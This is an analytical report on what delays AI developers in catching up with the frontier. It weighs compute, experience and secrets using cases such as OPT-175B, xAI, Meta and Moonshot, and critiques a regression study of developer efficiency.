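Ben Cottier made an early attempt to weigh compute, expertise and information in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). It covers the spread of models like GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that Cottier knew of, though he later doubted whether it was good enough to count. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3, without success.

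Cottier concluded that access to compute had been the main obstacle, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Data and algorithmic insights were not significant obstacles, because data was comparatively cheap and most of the insights became public. DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers, but they were held back because they did not realise how useful such models were and how predictably the models improved with scale.

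The Rethink Priorities study also gives a rough idea of how much compute an inexperienced team wastes. It estimates that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with a total compute budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, a team of about four people with two years of collective full-time experience could have done it, because they could afford more failed runs and less efficient training.

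At the growth rates used earlier, a fivefold compute disadvantage would set a rival back six or seven months if it could not buy the extra compute. Attributing that whole delay to inexperience would overstate its effect, because the top laboratories also pay less for compute by owning their chips. The estimates are also very uncertain, with 90% intervals of $0.5 million to $5 million for the smaller budget and $3 million to $30 million for the larger. They make it plausible that inexperience can multiply the compute a team needs, but they don't establish by how much.

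### Counting the days lost in a training run

Training logs offer a more direct way to measure the cost of mistakes. Meta released a 114-page logbook for OPT-175B, in which its engineers recorded the problems they dealt with while the model trained. According to figures collected in *OPT 175B*, a page of technical notes, the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 calendar days, although Susan Zhang of Meta gave the length as 56 days. It took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP on 992 chips (or 1,024, by another account), each performing 1.47 × 10^14 operations a second. Without interruptions, it would have taken

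4.3 × 10^23 ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10^14) = 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days.

Meta therefore lost 22 to 30 days, or roughly 40% to 50% of the run, depending on which run length and chip count are correct.

Experience would have prevented only some of these losses. To estimate how many, an analyst could sort the stoppages in the logbook by cause. A broken chip also stops an expert's run, although an expert may restart it sooner. An unsuitable setting that a veteran would have recognised should count in full. Ideally, the people judging each incident should not know how it turned out, because mistakes look obvious in hindsight. No one seems to have published such a count.

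*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) estimates that the whole OPT-175B project took 78 days, including 33 days of training. Tacit skill could therefore have saved at most 45 days, about 6% of the 23 months between the publication of GPT-3 and that of OPT-175B. Another four months passed between the end of training and the release of the paper, and for most of the remaining time the project had not started.

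A less experienced team might have lost more than 45 days. Meta's engineers also relied heavily on Megatron-LM, the chip-maker NVIDIA's open-source code for training large models. OpenAI had not released its own training software, so NVIDIA's researchers had to spend time writing theirs. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, thought a high-school student could do the same with an earlier version of Megatron-LM and enough money.

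More recent projects are harder to use in this way. *DAPO* records how many points each fix added to the score, but not how many days the team spent finding that fix. An analyst needs both that number and the date work began to estimate how much time experience would have saved.

### When the clock should start and stop

Publication dates can make a replication look slower or faster than it was. Meta started late, which makes OPT-175B look slow. Gopher looks fast because DeepMind was already scaling up language models months before GPT-3 came out. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that colleagues had begun this work soon after he joined in October 2019. GPT-3's publication date can mislead too, since Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the paper by four months.

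Knowing that something works also helps others replicate it. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3's existence sped up work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. This speedup doesn't bias a comparison between replicators with and without the recipe, because both know that the result is possible.

Failed attempts cause a different problem, because teams that give up seldom publish. Suppose three teams replicate a result after four, six and eight months, while two others are still trying after a year. The successful teams took six months on average, but the median for all five is eight. An analyst should record an unfinished attempt as "more than twelve months" rather than leave it out. RoseTTAFold's time to match AlphaFold 2 is likewise "more than seven months". If nobody knows how many teams tried, the published times probably make replication look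 easier than it is.

Even a complete recipe might leave out skills that depend on the leader's equipment. In a discussion included by Schneider and Hauser, Wang thought that a government that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for a few months would still lack hard-won expertise in managing huge clusters of chips, some of it perhaps specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for OpenAI. A rival with different chips would have to learn to manage its own. That time shouldn't count as lag caused by lacking the leader's skill, unless the leader's engineers could have learned faster.

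A better test would be to give the same complete recipe and the same chips to several teams with different levels of experience, and record when each team started and what caused each delay. Using a small model would keep the cost down, but researchers would learn little about the mistakes that appear only in very large runs.

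## Separating talent from experience by following people and new laboratories

Timing how long teams take to replicate a result can show how much a written recipe helps, but a fast team may owe its speed to ability rather than experience. It is also hard to separate the two by tracking researchers who change employers, because a veteran recruit brings both. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for a rival is probably very able, or OpenAI wouldn't have hired her. She has also watched large training runs go wrong, and she may remember settings that OpenAI never published.

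Comparing equally able recruits with and without experience of frontier training, at developers with similar compute, helps separate experience from talent. Suppose two companies have the same chips and data, and each hires ten researchers of equal ability. One hires from the leader and catches up in nine months. The other hires people who have never trained a large model and takes fourteen. The five-month difference is the combined value of experience and secrets. Suppose a third company hires ten people who left the leader two years ago and catches up in ten months, four months faster than the company with inexperienced recruits. The settings these people remember are out of date, but their skill at reading loss curves is probably less outdated, so experience accounts for about four of the five months.

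Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest substitutes are cases of companies that had enough money for chips and tried to buy everything else they needed.

### xAI from its announcement to Grok 4

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. The company said on its website that its staff had worked on or led the development of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several of Google's best-known systems. xAI's history is therefore evidence of how fast experienced developers can start again at a new laboratory rather than how fast novices learn.

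| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2023 | xAI announces its formation |
| 18 August 2023 | It finishes training a prototype, Grok-0 |
| 3 November 2023 | It gives some users early access to Grok-1 |
| September 2024 | It launches Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| 19 February 2025 | It introduces a beta version of Grok 3 |
| 9 July 2025 | It releases Grok 4 |

According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), Grok-0 approached the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B with half the training resources. Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5 on the benchmarks xAI chose, but scored 73% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 86% for GPT-4. xAI also tested the models on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics that came out after it had collected its training data. Grok-1 scored 59% and GPT-4 scored 68%. xAI's experienced team had overtaken GPT-3.5 within months but had not matched GPT-4, which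 OpenAI had released almost eight months earlier.

Grok 3 came much closer to the frontier. It scores 139.1 on Epoch AI's index, and the first model to score higher, OpenAI's o1, came out 2.1 months before the Grok 3 beta. xAI reached this point nineteen months after the company was announced, but only about five months after Colossus launched. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports that Grok 3 took 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. The timing suggests that xAI spent much of the nineteen months waiting for chips, so that period is a poor estimate of how long it takes to acquire skill.

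xAI's lag before Grok 3 is easy to exaggerate. Epoch AI dates that model to 9 April 2025, apparently because it became available to developers through xAI's API then. The day before, Grok 2 was 14.6 points below the frontier trend, a lag of 12.5 months at 14 points a year. But xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) shows that subscribers already had the model in February, and counting to that date gives 10.9 months. Even this is too long, because the best score had jumped by 6.6 points in a single day when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and at 14 points a year that jump counts as almost six months of progress. Matching Grok 2 to the first model that beat it gives a lag of 5.2 months. The February beta may have been somewhat weaker than the version Epoch AI scored, since xAI was still training it.

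By the same method, xAI's longest lag in this period came later, at 10.1 months on 16 February 2026, the day before Grok 4.20 came out. Grok 4 had scored 0.15 points below OpenAI's o3, and counting the two as tied shortens the lag to 8.2 months.

xAI also seems to have bought its small lag with extra compute, since Grok 4 scored below GPT-5 despite taking about seven times as much by Epoch AI's estimates. That excess is worth seven to nine months at the growth rates used earlier. With a budget the size of GPT-5's, then, xAI might have been ten to twelve months behind instead of three. This is the largest know-how remainder that any of these cases suggests, and it belongs to a company full of veterans.

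The estimate is uncertain because both compute figures are speculative, and halving the one for Grok 4 would cut the estimate by two or three months. Epoch AI does think Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, but that may have been a choice. A company with spare chips and a late start may reasonably waste compute to save time, and its engineers may know how to train with less.

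### Meta before and after its hiring spree

Meta is a better case for studying people, because it had plenty of money before and after it changed its staff. Its experience of training a near-frontier model did not keep it near the frontier. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1-405B was 1.1 months behind the frontier by matching, but nine months later Llama 4 Maverick was 6.8 months behind. Llama 4 was not a reasoning model, but that explains only part of the slip, since it was also 5.5 months behind the best non-reasoning models.

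Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then recruited from other companies. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, reported in June that he was said to be personally recruiting a 50-person team. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo at the end of the month, Zuckerberg named eleven other recruits. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware company.

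Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) appeared on 8 April 2026, after what the company called nine months of rebuilding its pre-training methods and software. Meta had been 18.8 months behind the day before, when Llama 4 was still its best model, and Muse Spark reduced that lag to 4.6 months.

| Developer | Model | Release | Score | First better model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 139.1 | o1 | 2.1 |
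| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | o3 | 2.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | o1-mini | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
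| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.9 |

*Lag on the day of release, calculated from Epoch AI's scores of September 2026. Grok 3 is dated to its beta.*

Most of the fall in Meta's lag from 18.8 months to 4.6 comes from Meta having released nothing better for a year, so it overstates any effect of hiring. Measured at each release, the lag fell only from 6.8 months for Llama 4 to 4.6 for Muse Spark, and it was back up to 6.9 for Muse Spark 1.1. Muse Spark scored 19.5 points more than Llama 4, while the frontier trend rose by 14. Adding reasoning might account for all of the 5.5-point difference, since DeepSeek gained 6.6 points when it turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, so Meta did not need to poach anyone to learn the basics.

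Meta's figures are also consistent with a modest effect. The company says it can now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute, based on a series of small models. If methods everywhere became six times as efficient during that year, a tenfold gain leaves a factor of 1.7 for catching up, equivalent to about two months. If they became three times as efficient, it leaves a factor of 3.3, or about five months.

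These two to five months reflect the combined effect of everything Meta changed, including much besides the eleven researchers. Meta bought a stake in a data supplier and had over 1,000 physicians help prepare health data. Fortune (2026) describes a separate unit that worked on a "data engine" for improving the models. It also reports that the reorganisation left staff disoriented, so the new team may have worked more slowly than it would have in a settled company.

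The lags also depend on which index, and which edition of it, is used to measure them. In an earlier edition of its index, Epoch AI gave Muse Spark 155.1 instead of 152.6, which would have made its lag 2.0 months. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), based on a different index, puts that model level with GPT-5.4, which was four months old, and finds that Meta gained eight points in three months. The same update gained less than two points on Epoch AI's index.

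Moonshot's results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that experience at a leading US developer is essential. It released Kimi K3 a week after Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and K3 scored three points higher on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranks K3 above both Meta's model and xAI's Grok 4.5, with 57 points against 51 and 54. Moonshot had far less money than Meta or xAI and was not competing for the same researchers, a point Kahn and Goldman (2026) make about young Chinese developers in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. K3 suggests that a developer can get within about five months of the frontier without hiring the leader's veterans. It doesn't show that experience is unimportant, because Moonshot's staff had already trained several large models of their own and, if Anthropic's allegations are right, also had a great deal of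 help from Claude.

### Companies that stayed behind

Nvidia makes the chips that most of the others are short of, yet its Nemotron 3 Ultra was 14 months behind when it came out in June 2026. Google had released a better model in March 2025. Nvidia probably doesn't lack able engineers either, but it earns its money by selling chips and may have chosen not to use enough of them on one model to reach the frontier. Amazon's Nova Pro, its only model on Epoch AI's list, also lagged. It came out in December 2024 and scored below the original GPT-4, which was then almost 21 months old. The two cases show that money and access to chips are not enough, but they don't show what held either company back.

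Thinking Machines had the opposite mix. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it with a team that included several former OpenAI researchers. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and released two models called Inkling a year later. Inkling-Small, the better one on Epoch AI's index, was 9.2 months behind. If experience were the main thing separating the leader from its rivals, this team should have done better.

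However, $2 billion is less than half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Kahn and Goldman say new companies may struggle to get enough chips because Nvidia gives priority to customers who order in bulk. The two Inkling scores are also odd, since the model called "Small" scored 1.4 points higher than the other, though that difference is well within the margin of error. Thinking Machines therefore fits an explanation based on compute at least as well as one based on people.

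Mistral, a French developer that has hired from OpenAI, provides similar evidence. It was three and a half months behind the leaders in July 2024 and 16 months behind in April 2026, while the leaders' budgets grew enormously. Experienced staff evidently couldn't make up for that budget growth, although Mistral may also have concentrated on smaller, cheaper models.

Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, shouldn't count as a failure or a success, because its lag can't be measured while it isn't trying to sell a model. It raised $1 billion in late 2024 and had released no model by January 2026, but Sutskever had said that it might not release one until it had made a fundamental breakthrough in safety.

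### What happens when experienced people leave

If a few experienced people matter a great deal, a developer should fall behind after losing them. Several leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team left in early 2026, but Alibaba's lag then shrank. It was 8.2 months with Qwen 3.5 Plus in February, 7.8 months with Qwen 3.6 Plus at the end of March, 5.2 months with Qwen3.7-Max in May and 4.9 months with Qwen 3.8 Max in August.

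The leaders may still have mattered. The models of March and May probably drew on work they had started, and their methods would have remained in Alibaba's code. Alibaba also allegedly copied from Claude between May and July, just before Qwen 3.8 Max. That can't explain most of the improvement by 19 May, but it may explain part of what followed. Without the departures, Alibaba might have caught up further. The later releases do rule out a large and immediate loss that nothing else made up for. That fits the idea that a team's skill is spread over many people and much of it is already in software.

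Moves in the other direction are even less informative. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI. Thinking Machines had not yet released a large model, so there is no earlier lag to compare with Inkling's. OpenAI was already at the frontier, and Kahn and Goldman report that the three would work under its head of applications rather than its head of research. Any effect they had on training would be impossible to separate from the work of everyone else there.

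The reasons for leaving complicate such tests too. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, though the reporters also consider a shortage of chips and an unclear product plan. If people leave because a company is short of chips, the company will do badly afterwards whether or not their skill was important. An analyst would learn more from departures unrelated to the company's prospects, such as those caused by illness or family moves, but these are rare and seldom public.

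### What insiders know

Buck and Anders, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have estimated the value of being inside a leading AI company. Buck guesses that a job at a frontier developer, with access to its private information, would be as useful to him as learning everything about 2.5 months earlier than he otherwise would. He considered how much sooner insiders learn about safety work, what the models can do, and training methods. The company staff he asked gave a similar figure on average, but he did not do a proper survey.

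Buck was asking which information would help him make AI go well, so these 2.5 months can't be read directly as the part of a rival's lag due to secrets. He considers training methods the least important of the three areas, partly because most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI doesn't depend on them. He also thinks the training data mixture is an unimportant secret, but a rival building a model might value it more than anything else. His estimate starts from a well-connected researcher who already hears a lot of gossip. The figure could therefore be too low or too high for a rival, and it leaves out tacit skill, because even a perfect view of a company's documents would not give the researcher practice in running its training.

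Buck's examples are more useful than his total. He says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the better rule for dividing compute between model size and data before DeepMind published it. Knowing the rule would have saved outsiders several months, but it gave the leaders no advantage over each other. He has also heard that OpenAI kept quiet about training models to reason while wrongly assuming that other companies already knew about it. Collins's laser scientists also had trouble telling which parts of their knowledge were special. In another of Buck's examples, OpenAI's staff seem to have learned early that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. A recruit can pass on a negative result like that in one sentence, and it may save a rival months of experiments.

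Companies' own accounts differ on whether the difficulty lies in ideas or in engineering. In 2023 xAI said that engineering mattered as much as data and learning algorithms. It described keeping tens of thousands of chips in step for months despite manufacturing defects, loose connections and occasional random bit flips, and said it had built systems to detect and handle each kind of failure automatically. Meta credited better architecture, optimisation and data for Muse Spark, but also said that large-scale reinforcement learning is notoriously unstable and that its new software had made the gains from it predictable.

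Both accounts come from interested parties, and xAI's ended by inviting readers to apply for a job on its engineering team. An advantage in either ideas or engineering can also come from secrets or from skill. xAI's engineers presumably needed experience to write their software, but a new colleague could then use it without that experience. An engineering advantage can therefore be a written secret, while coming up with an idea can depend on tacit judgement about which experiments to try next.

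### Measuring talent directly

An analyst who could measure talent separately could subtract its contribution to a rival's lag. Pay is the obvious measure, but it doesn't separate talent from experience. Fortune (2025) relays a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Altman was losing staff to Meta at the time, so his claim may be unreliable. Even an exact figure would combine the price of a veteran's talent, experience and secrets. It might also include a premium for damaging a competitor, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

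Junior salaries are more informative because new researchers have little frontier experience to sell. Epoch AI estimates that they earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Epoch AI also observes that most Chinese researchers who go to US institutions stay there. The leaders can therefore probably attract more of the ablest people who are willing to move. The pay gap doesn't show that DeepSeek's staff are less able, because a company hiring from a separate labour market can get equally good people for less.

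Publications measure openness as much as ability. DeepSeek describes its methods in detail, while OpenAI keeps its most valuable ones secret, so a count of papers would favour DeepSeek. Thinking Machines published several papers and blog posts on training methods before it had any large model to show. People finish most of their education before they train a frontier model, so a measure based on education doesn't mix talent with experience. But it is a coarse measure, and among people OpenAI or DeepSeek would consider hiring, a doctorate from a good university is probably a weak sign of who is better.

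These measures would work better inside a single company, which could pair recruits with similar degrees and early publications, only one of whom had trained frontier models elsewhere. Both would use the same chips, data and code, so the veteran would have no advantage from anything the company had already written down. The company could then compare how often their experiments succeed and how much compute they waste. The veteran might bring secrets from her previous employer, but their value should fade within a year or so. An advantage in skill would shrink only as the newcomer learned.

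## What a statistical comparison of developers can show

Each of the cases so far rests on a few models from one company. A regression can pool hundreds of models and estimate how far each developer's models score above or below what their training compute and release date predict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They use "secret sauce" to mean whatever makes one developer systematically more efficient than another.

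Most of their data come from a leaderboard that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran until March 2025. They added closed models from other sources and left out reasoning models. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, the public test of knowledge.

### From test scores to compute factors

The regression is

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

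where y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. It makes a rise from 90% to 95% count for more than a rise from 50% to 55%, which usually takes less compute.

Models released in the same one of three periods share a period effect, so it captures improvements that reach all developers. All of a company's models share a developer effect. Ten major developers each have their own effect, while the rest fall into three groups by size, with small developers as the baseline. The model effect is whatever remains.

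In the full sample β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, which means a typical small developer would need 2.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek to get the same score. For Microsoft the factor is 60.5.

The period effects imply that methods improved by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about nineteen months apart, so methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, close to RAND's threefold. But all of that gain came between the first and second periods. Among the major developers alone, the factor is only 2.2, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

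### Dividing the credit between causes

Mertens and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

Suppose a developer scores 60 on a test if it has both chips and training skill, and 0 if it lacks either. An analyst who adds the two factors one at a time would credit all 60 points to whichever is added second. The Shapley method averages over every possible order, so it credits 30 points to each. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't predict how much a real developer would gain from skill, which is 60 points if it already has chips and nothing if it doesn't.

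Real inputs can behave a little like this. In figures that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites from Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer that switched designs and also increased its compute thirtyfold would multiply its effective compute by 780, and the credit for that depends on the order:

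| Order | Gain from compute | Gain from the transformer | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 30× | 26× | 51% |
| Transformer first | 124× | 6.3× | 72% |
| Shapley average | – | – | 62% |

*Shares are of the logarithm of the total gain.*

Mertens and colleagues' study divides up the variation in log-odds that its regression explains. The order in which factors enter the regression matters because developers with efficient methods may also have the most compute, and any variation the two factors share is credited to whichever enters first.

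The regression assumes that a company's methods multiply its compute by the same factor at every scale, so it cannot represent inputs that work only in combination. The study tested whether the effect of compute changed over time and found no significant change, but it had too few models to test whether the effect differs between companies. If experience matters most in the largest runs, as engineers' accounts suggest, this regression would not show it.

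In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models. Developer effects explain as much as 34% in some smaller samples.

Among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for compute and period. Some of this difference probably comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for writing code may do badly on a test of general knowledge. The same staff can evidently produce models of very different efficiency, so a single number for a company's skill is a rough summary at best.

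### Why scale gets most of the credit at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. For the best model in each period, Mertens and colleagues added up the parts of the regression's prediction and calculated compute's share of the total. That share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last.

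Between those two models the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3 and the model effect −1.3. Compute's contribution exceeds the total improvement because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression would predict for an OpenAI model of its size.

It's odd, though, that the best model of the first period is Llama 2 rather than GPT-4, a much stronger model that OpenAI had released in March 2023. With Llama 2 as the starting point, frontier compute appears to grow about 5,000-fold in roughly nineteen months, compared with 13-fold at RAND's rate of fivefold a year. Much of the growth being credited is therefore the difference between a medium-sized open model and a huge closed one.

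### Explaining variation and explaining delay

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short announcement of the study, states that "scale alone" explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance. This doesn't imply that compute explains the same share of a rival's lag.

Compute would explain a lot of the variation in this sample even if two leading developers had identical chips and skill caused the whole lag between them. This is because the sample covers such a wide range of compute, with a model at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Similarly, age explains most of the variation in height among schoolchildren, but it can't explain why one ten-year-old is shorter than another.

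On a logarithmic scale, a compute factor of 4.6 is less than a fifth as large as 5,000-fold growth. But if effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier calculations, a developer that needs 4.6 times as much compute as the leader is nearly seven months behind, which would be most of a typical rival's lag.

### OpenAI's estimated advantage over DeepSeek

An analyst has to compare two specific developers to convert the regression results into months. In the full sample, OpenAI's effect is 0.805 and DeepSeek's is 0.282, a difference of 0.523. OpenAI's advantage is therefore a factor of 10^(0.523 ÷ 0.789), or 4.6.

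| Sample | OpenAI's effect | DeepSeek's effect | β | OpenAI's advantage | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.805 (0.692) | 0.282 (0.224) | 0.789 | 4.6× | 7 |
| 122 models from major developers | −0.913 (0.623) | −1.160 (0.327) | 0.885 | 1.9× | 3 |
| The larger 61 of those 122 | 2.726 (0.346) | 2.434 (0.201) | 0.467 | 4.2× | 6 |

*Standard errors in brackets. The last two columns are arithmetic from the study's coefficients, at 15-fold yearly growth. The baseline differs between the full sample and the others, but it cancels when one developer's effect is subtracted from the other's.*

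The standard error shows how far an estimate would typically miss by chance. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error before researchers treat it as distinguishable from zero. Mertens and colleagues report an error for each company but not for the difference between two companies, which depends on how closely the two errors move together. Still, the error of the difference can't be smaller than one error minus the other:

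- In the full sample it is at least 0.692 − 0.224 = 0.468, so the difference of 0.523 is at most 1.1 standard errors.
- Among the major developers it is at least 0.623 − 0.327 = 0.296, so the difference of 0.247 is at most 0.8 standard errors.

Neither advantage is statistically distinguishable from zero, even in the most favourable case. The 95% interval for the full sample would then run from DeepSeek being about three times as efficient as OpenAI to OpenAI being 67 times as efficient as DeepSeek, or from DeepSeek being five months ahead to nineteen months behind. The larger models give the strongest result, at most 2.0 standard errors from zero, but with only ten companies the usual significance threshold rises to about 2.3.

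The published standard errors may also be too small. Mertens and colleagues cluster them by developer, but when each developer also has its own effect, that method captures little of the chance variation in which models a company contributed. If the 41-fold spread between models follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, detecting a 4.6-fold advantage would take about seven models from each company, and detecting a 1.9-fold advantage would take about forty. The study's outside compute estimates cover sixteen closed models across all companies, so OpenAI probably has fewer than sixteen.

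After R1 came out in January 2025, Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's V3 base model with those of the leading US developers and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency. This lag isn't directly comparable with the seven months, because it counts progress in methods alone. Six months of such progress is a factor of 1.7 if methods improve threefold a year, or 2.4 if they improve sixfold, so Epoch AI's guess is much closer to the 1.9-fold advantage than to the 4.6-fold one.

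### What goes into a developer effect

Even a precise estimate of the developer effect would not measure tacit skill alone. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence among the effect's possible sources. The developer effect is therefore similar to the know-how remainder, except that it also includes the effects of data and distillation.

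Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest company effects, each worth a factor of about 60. If these effects measured skill, Microsoft would be almost six times as efficient as OpenAI, a lead of about eight months. Few people would have guessed this in early 2025, and Nvidia's and Microsoft's small models suggest another explanation.

Microsoft's best-known small models from this period are the Phi family. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says that the earlier Phi models "largely distill" the abilities of GPT-4. For Phi-4, 40% of the pre-training text was synthetic and another 15% was rewritten web pages. The regression includes the compute Microsoft used to train Phi-4 but not the compute OpenAI used to train the teacher model.

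Some of Phi-4's efficiency came from Microsoft's own work. With 14 billion parameters, it outscored its teacher GPT-4o by 56.1 to 50.6 on GPQA and by 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH. Abdin and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that their methods went beyond distillation. They also tested several data mixtures on smaller models, where a mainly synthetic mixture scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU-Pro than an even split of synthetic text, filtered web pages and rewritten web pages. Near the middle of that benchmark's scale, this equals the gain from two to three times the compute. Finding the right mixture presumably took judgement, but Microsoft has since published the proportions.

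The choice of test also favours Microsoft. A model that Abdin and colleagues trained only on synthetic data scored 4 points higher than an earlier Phi model on MMLU-Pro but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Phi-4 itself came within three points of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, but on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, it scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. A regression on SimpleQA scores would probably give Microsoft a much smaller effect. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with hard mathematics problems, where developer effects mattered somewhat more and the spread between a company's own models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold.

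Nvidia's case is clearer because the missing compute is easy to calculate. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made its Minitron models. Nvidia took a 15.6-billion-parameter model, cut out the parts that contributed least, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original on 94 billion tokens. It had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens.

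The study by Mertens and colleagues lists Minitron 4B's training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP. That matches the compute needed to train it on 94 billion tokens, without counting the compute used to train its parent model, which was about 316 times as much.

Minitron 4B is also the study's main example of how efficient small models have become. It scored 18.0% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above the 16.6% of Google's older Flan-UL2, with a fiftieth of the compute. If the parent's compute is included, Minitron took about six times as much as Flan-UL2. Muralidharan and colleagues make a more careful claim, a 1.8-fold saving for the whole family of three models, including the parent. They also found, for example, that thinning every layer of the model works better than removing whole layers, but only after some retraining. They published such findings as a list of best practices, so other developers can use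 them without repeating the experiments.

Nvidia's advantage also reverses among larger models. In the sample of 61, it is the only major developer without an effect of its own, so it must be the baseline. Every other company scores at least 2.0 log-odds higher, which, taken literally, makes them more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. That figure probably comes from one or two unusual models, but it shows that a company's effect in one size range may be a poor predictor of its effect in another.

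Distillation could also distort the comparison between OpenAI and DeepSeek. If training on OpenAI's outputs made DeepSeek three times more efficient, DeepSeek's own methods would be only a third as efficient as its estimated effect suggests. OpenAI's real advantage in the full sample would then be about 14-fold instead of 4.6-fold.

### Errors in the compute figures

The regression can only be as good as its figures for compute, and both sides of this comparison have problems.

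Mertens and colleagues estimate training compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, but for DeepSeek's V3 they seem to have counted inactive parameters too. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The study's figure for V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion parameters. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters and gets about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, eighteen times less.

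Overstating a model's compute makes its developer look inefficient. If just over half of DeepSeek's models in the sample had an error this large, correcting it would remove OpenAI's entire 4.6-fold advantage. Correcting it in less than a quarter of the models would be enough to remove the 1.9-fold advantage. These fractions are approximate, because a correction would also change the other coefficients.

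The same error affects the result about scale. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates for closed models, which makes V3 the best model of the last period. They calculate that V3 took about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The multiple is only about four when compute is calculated from active parameters, and at the same β, a fourfold increase explains only about a quarter of the improvement in log-odds.

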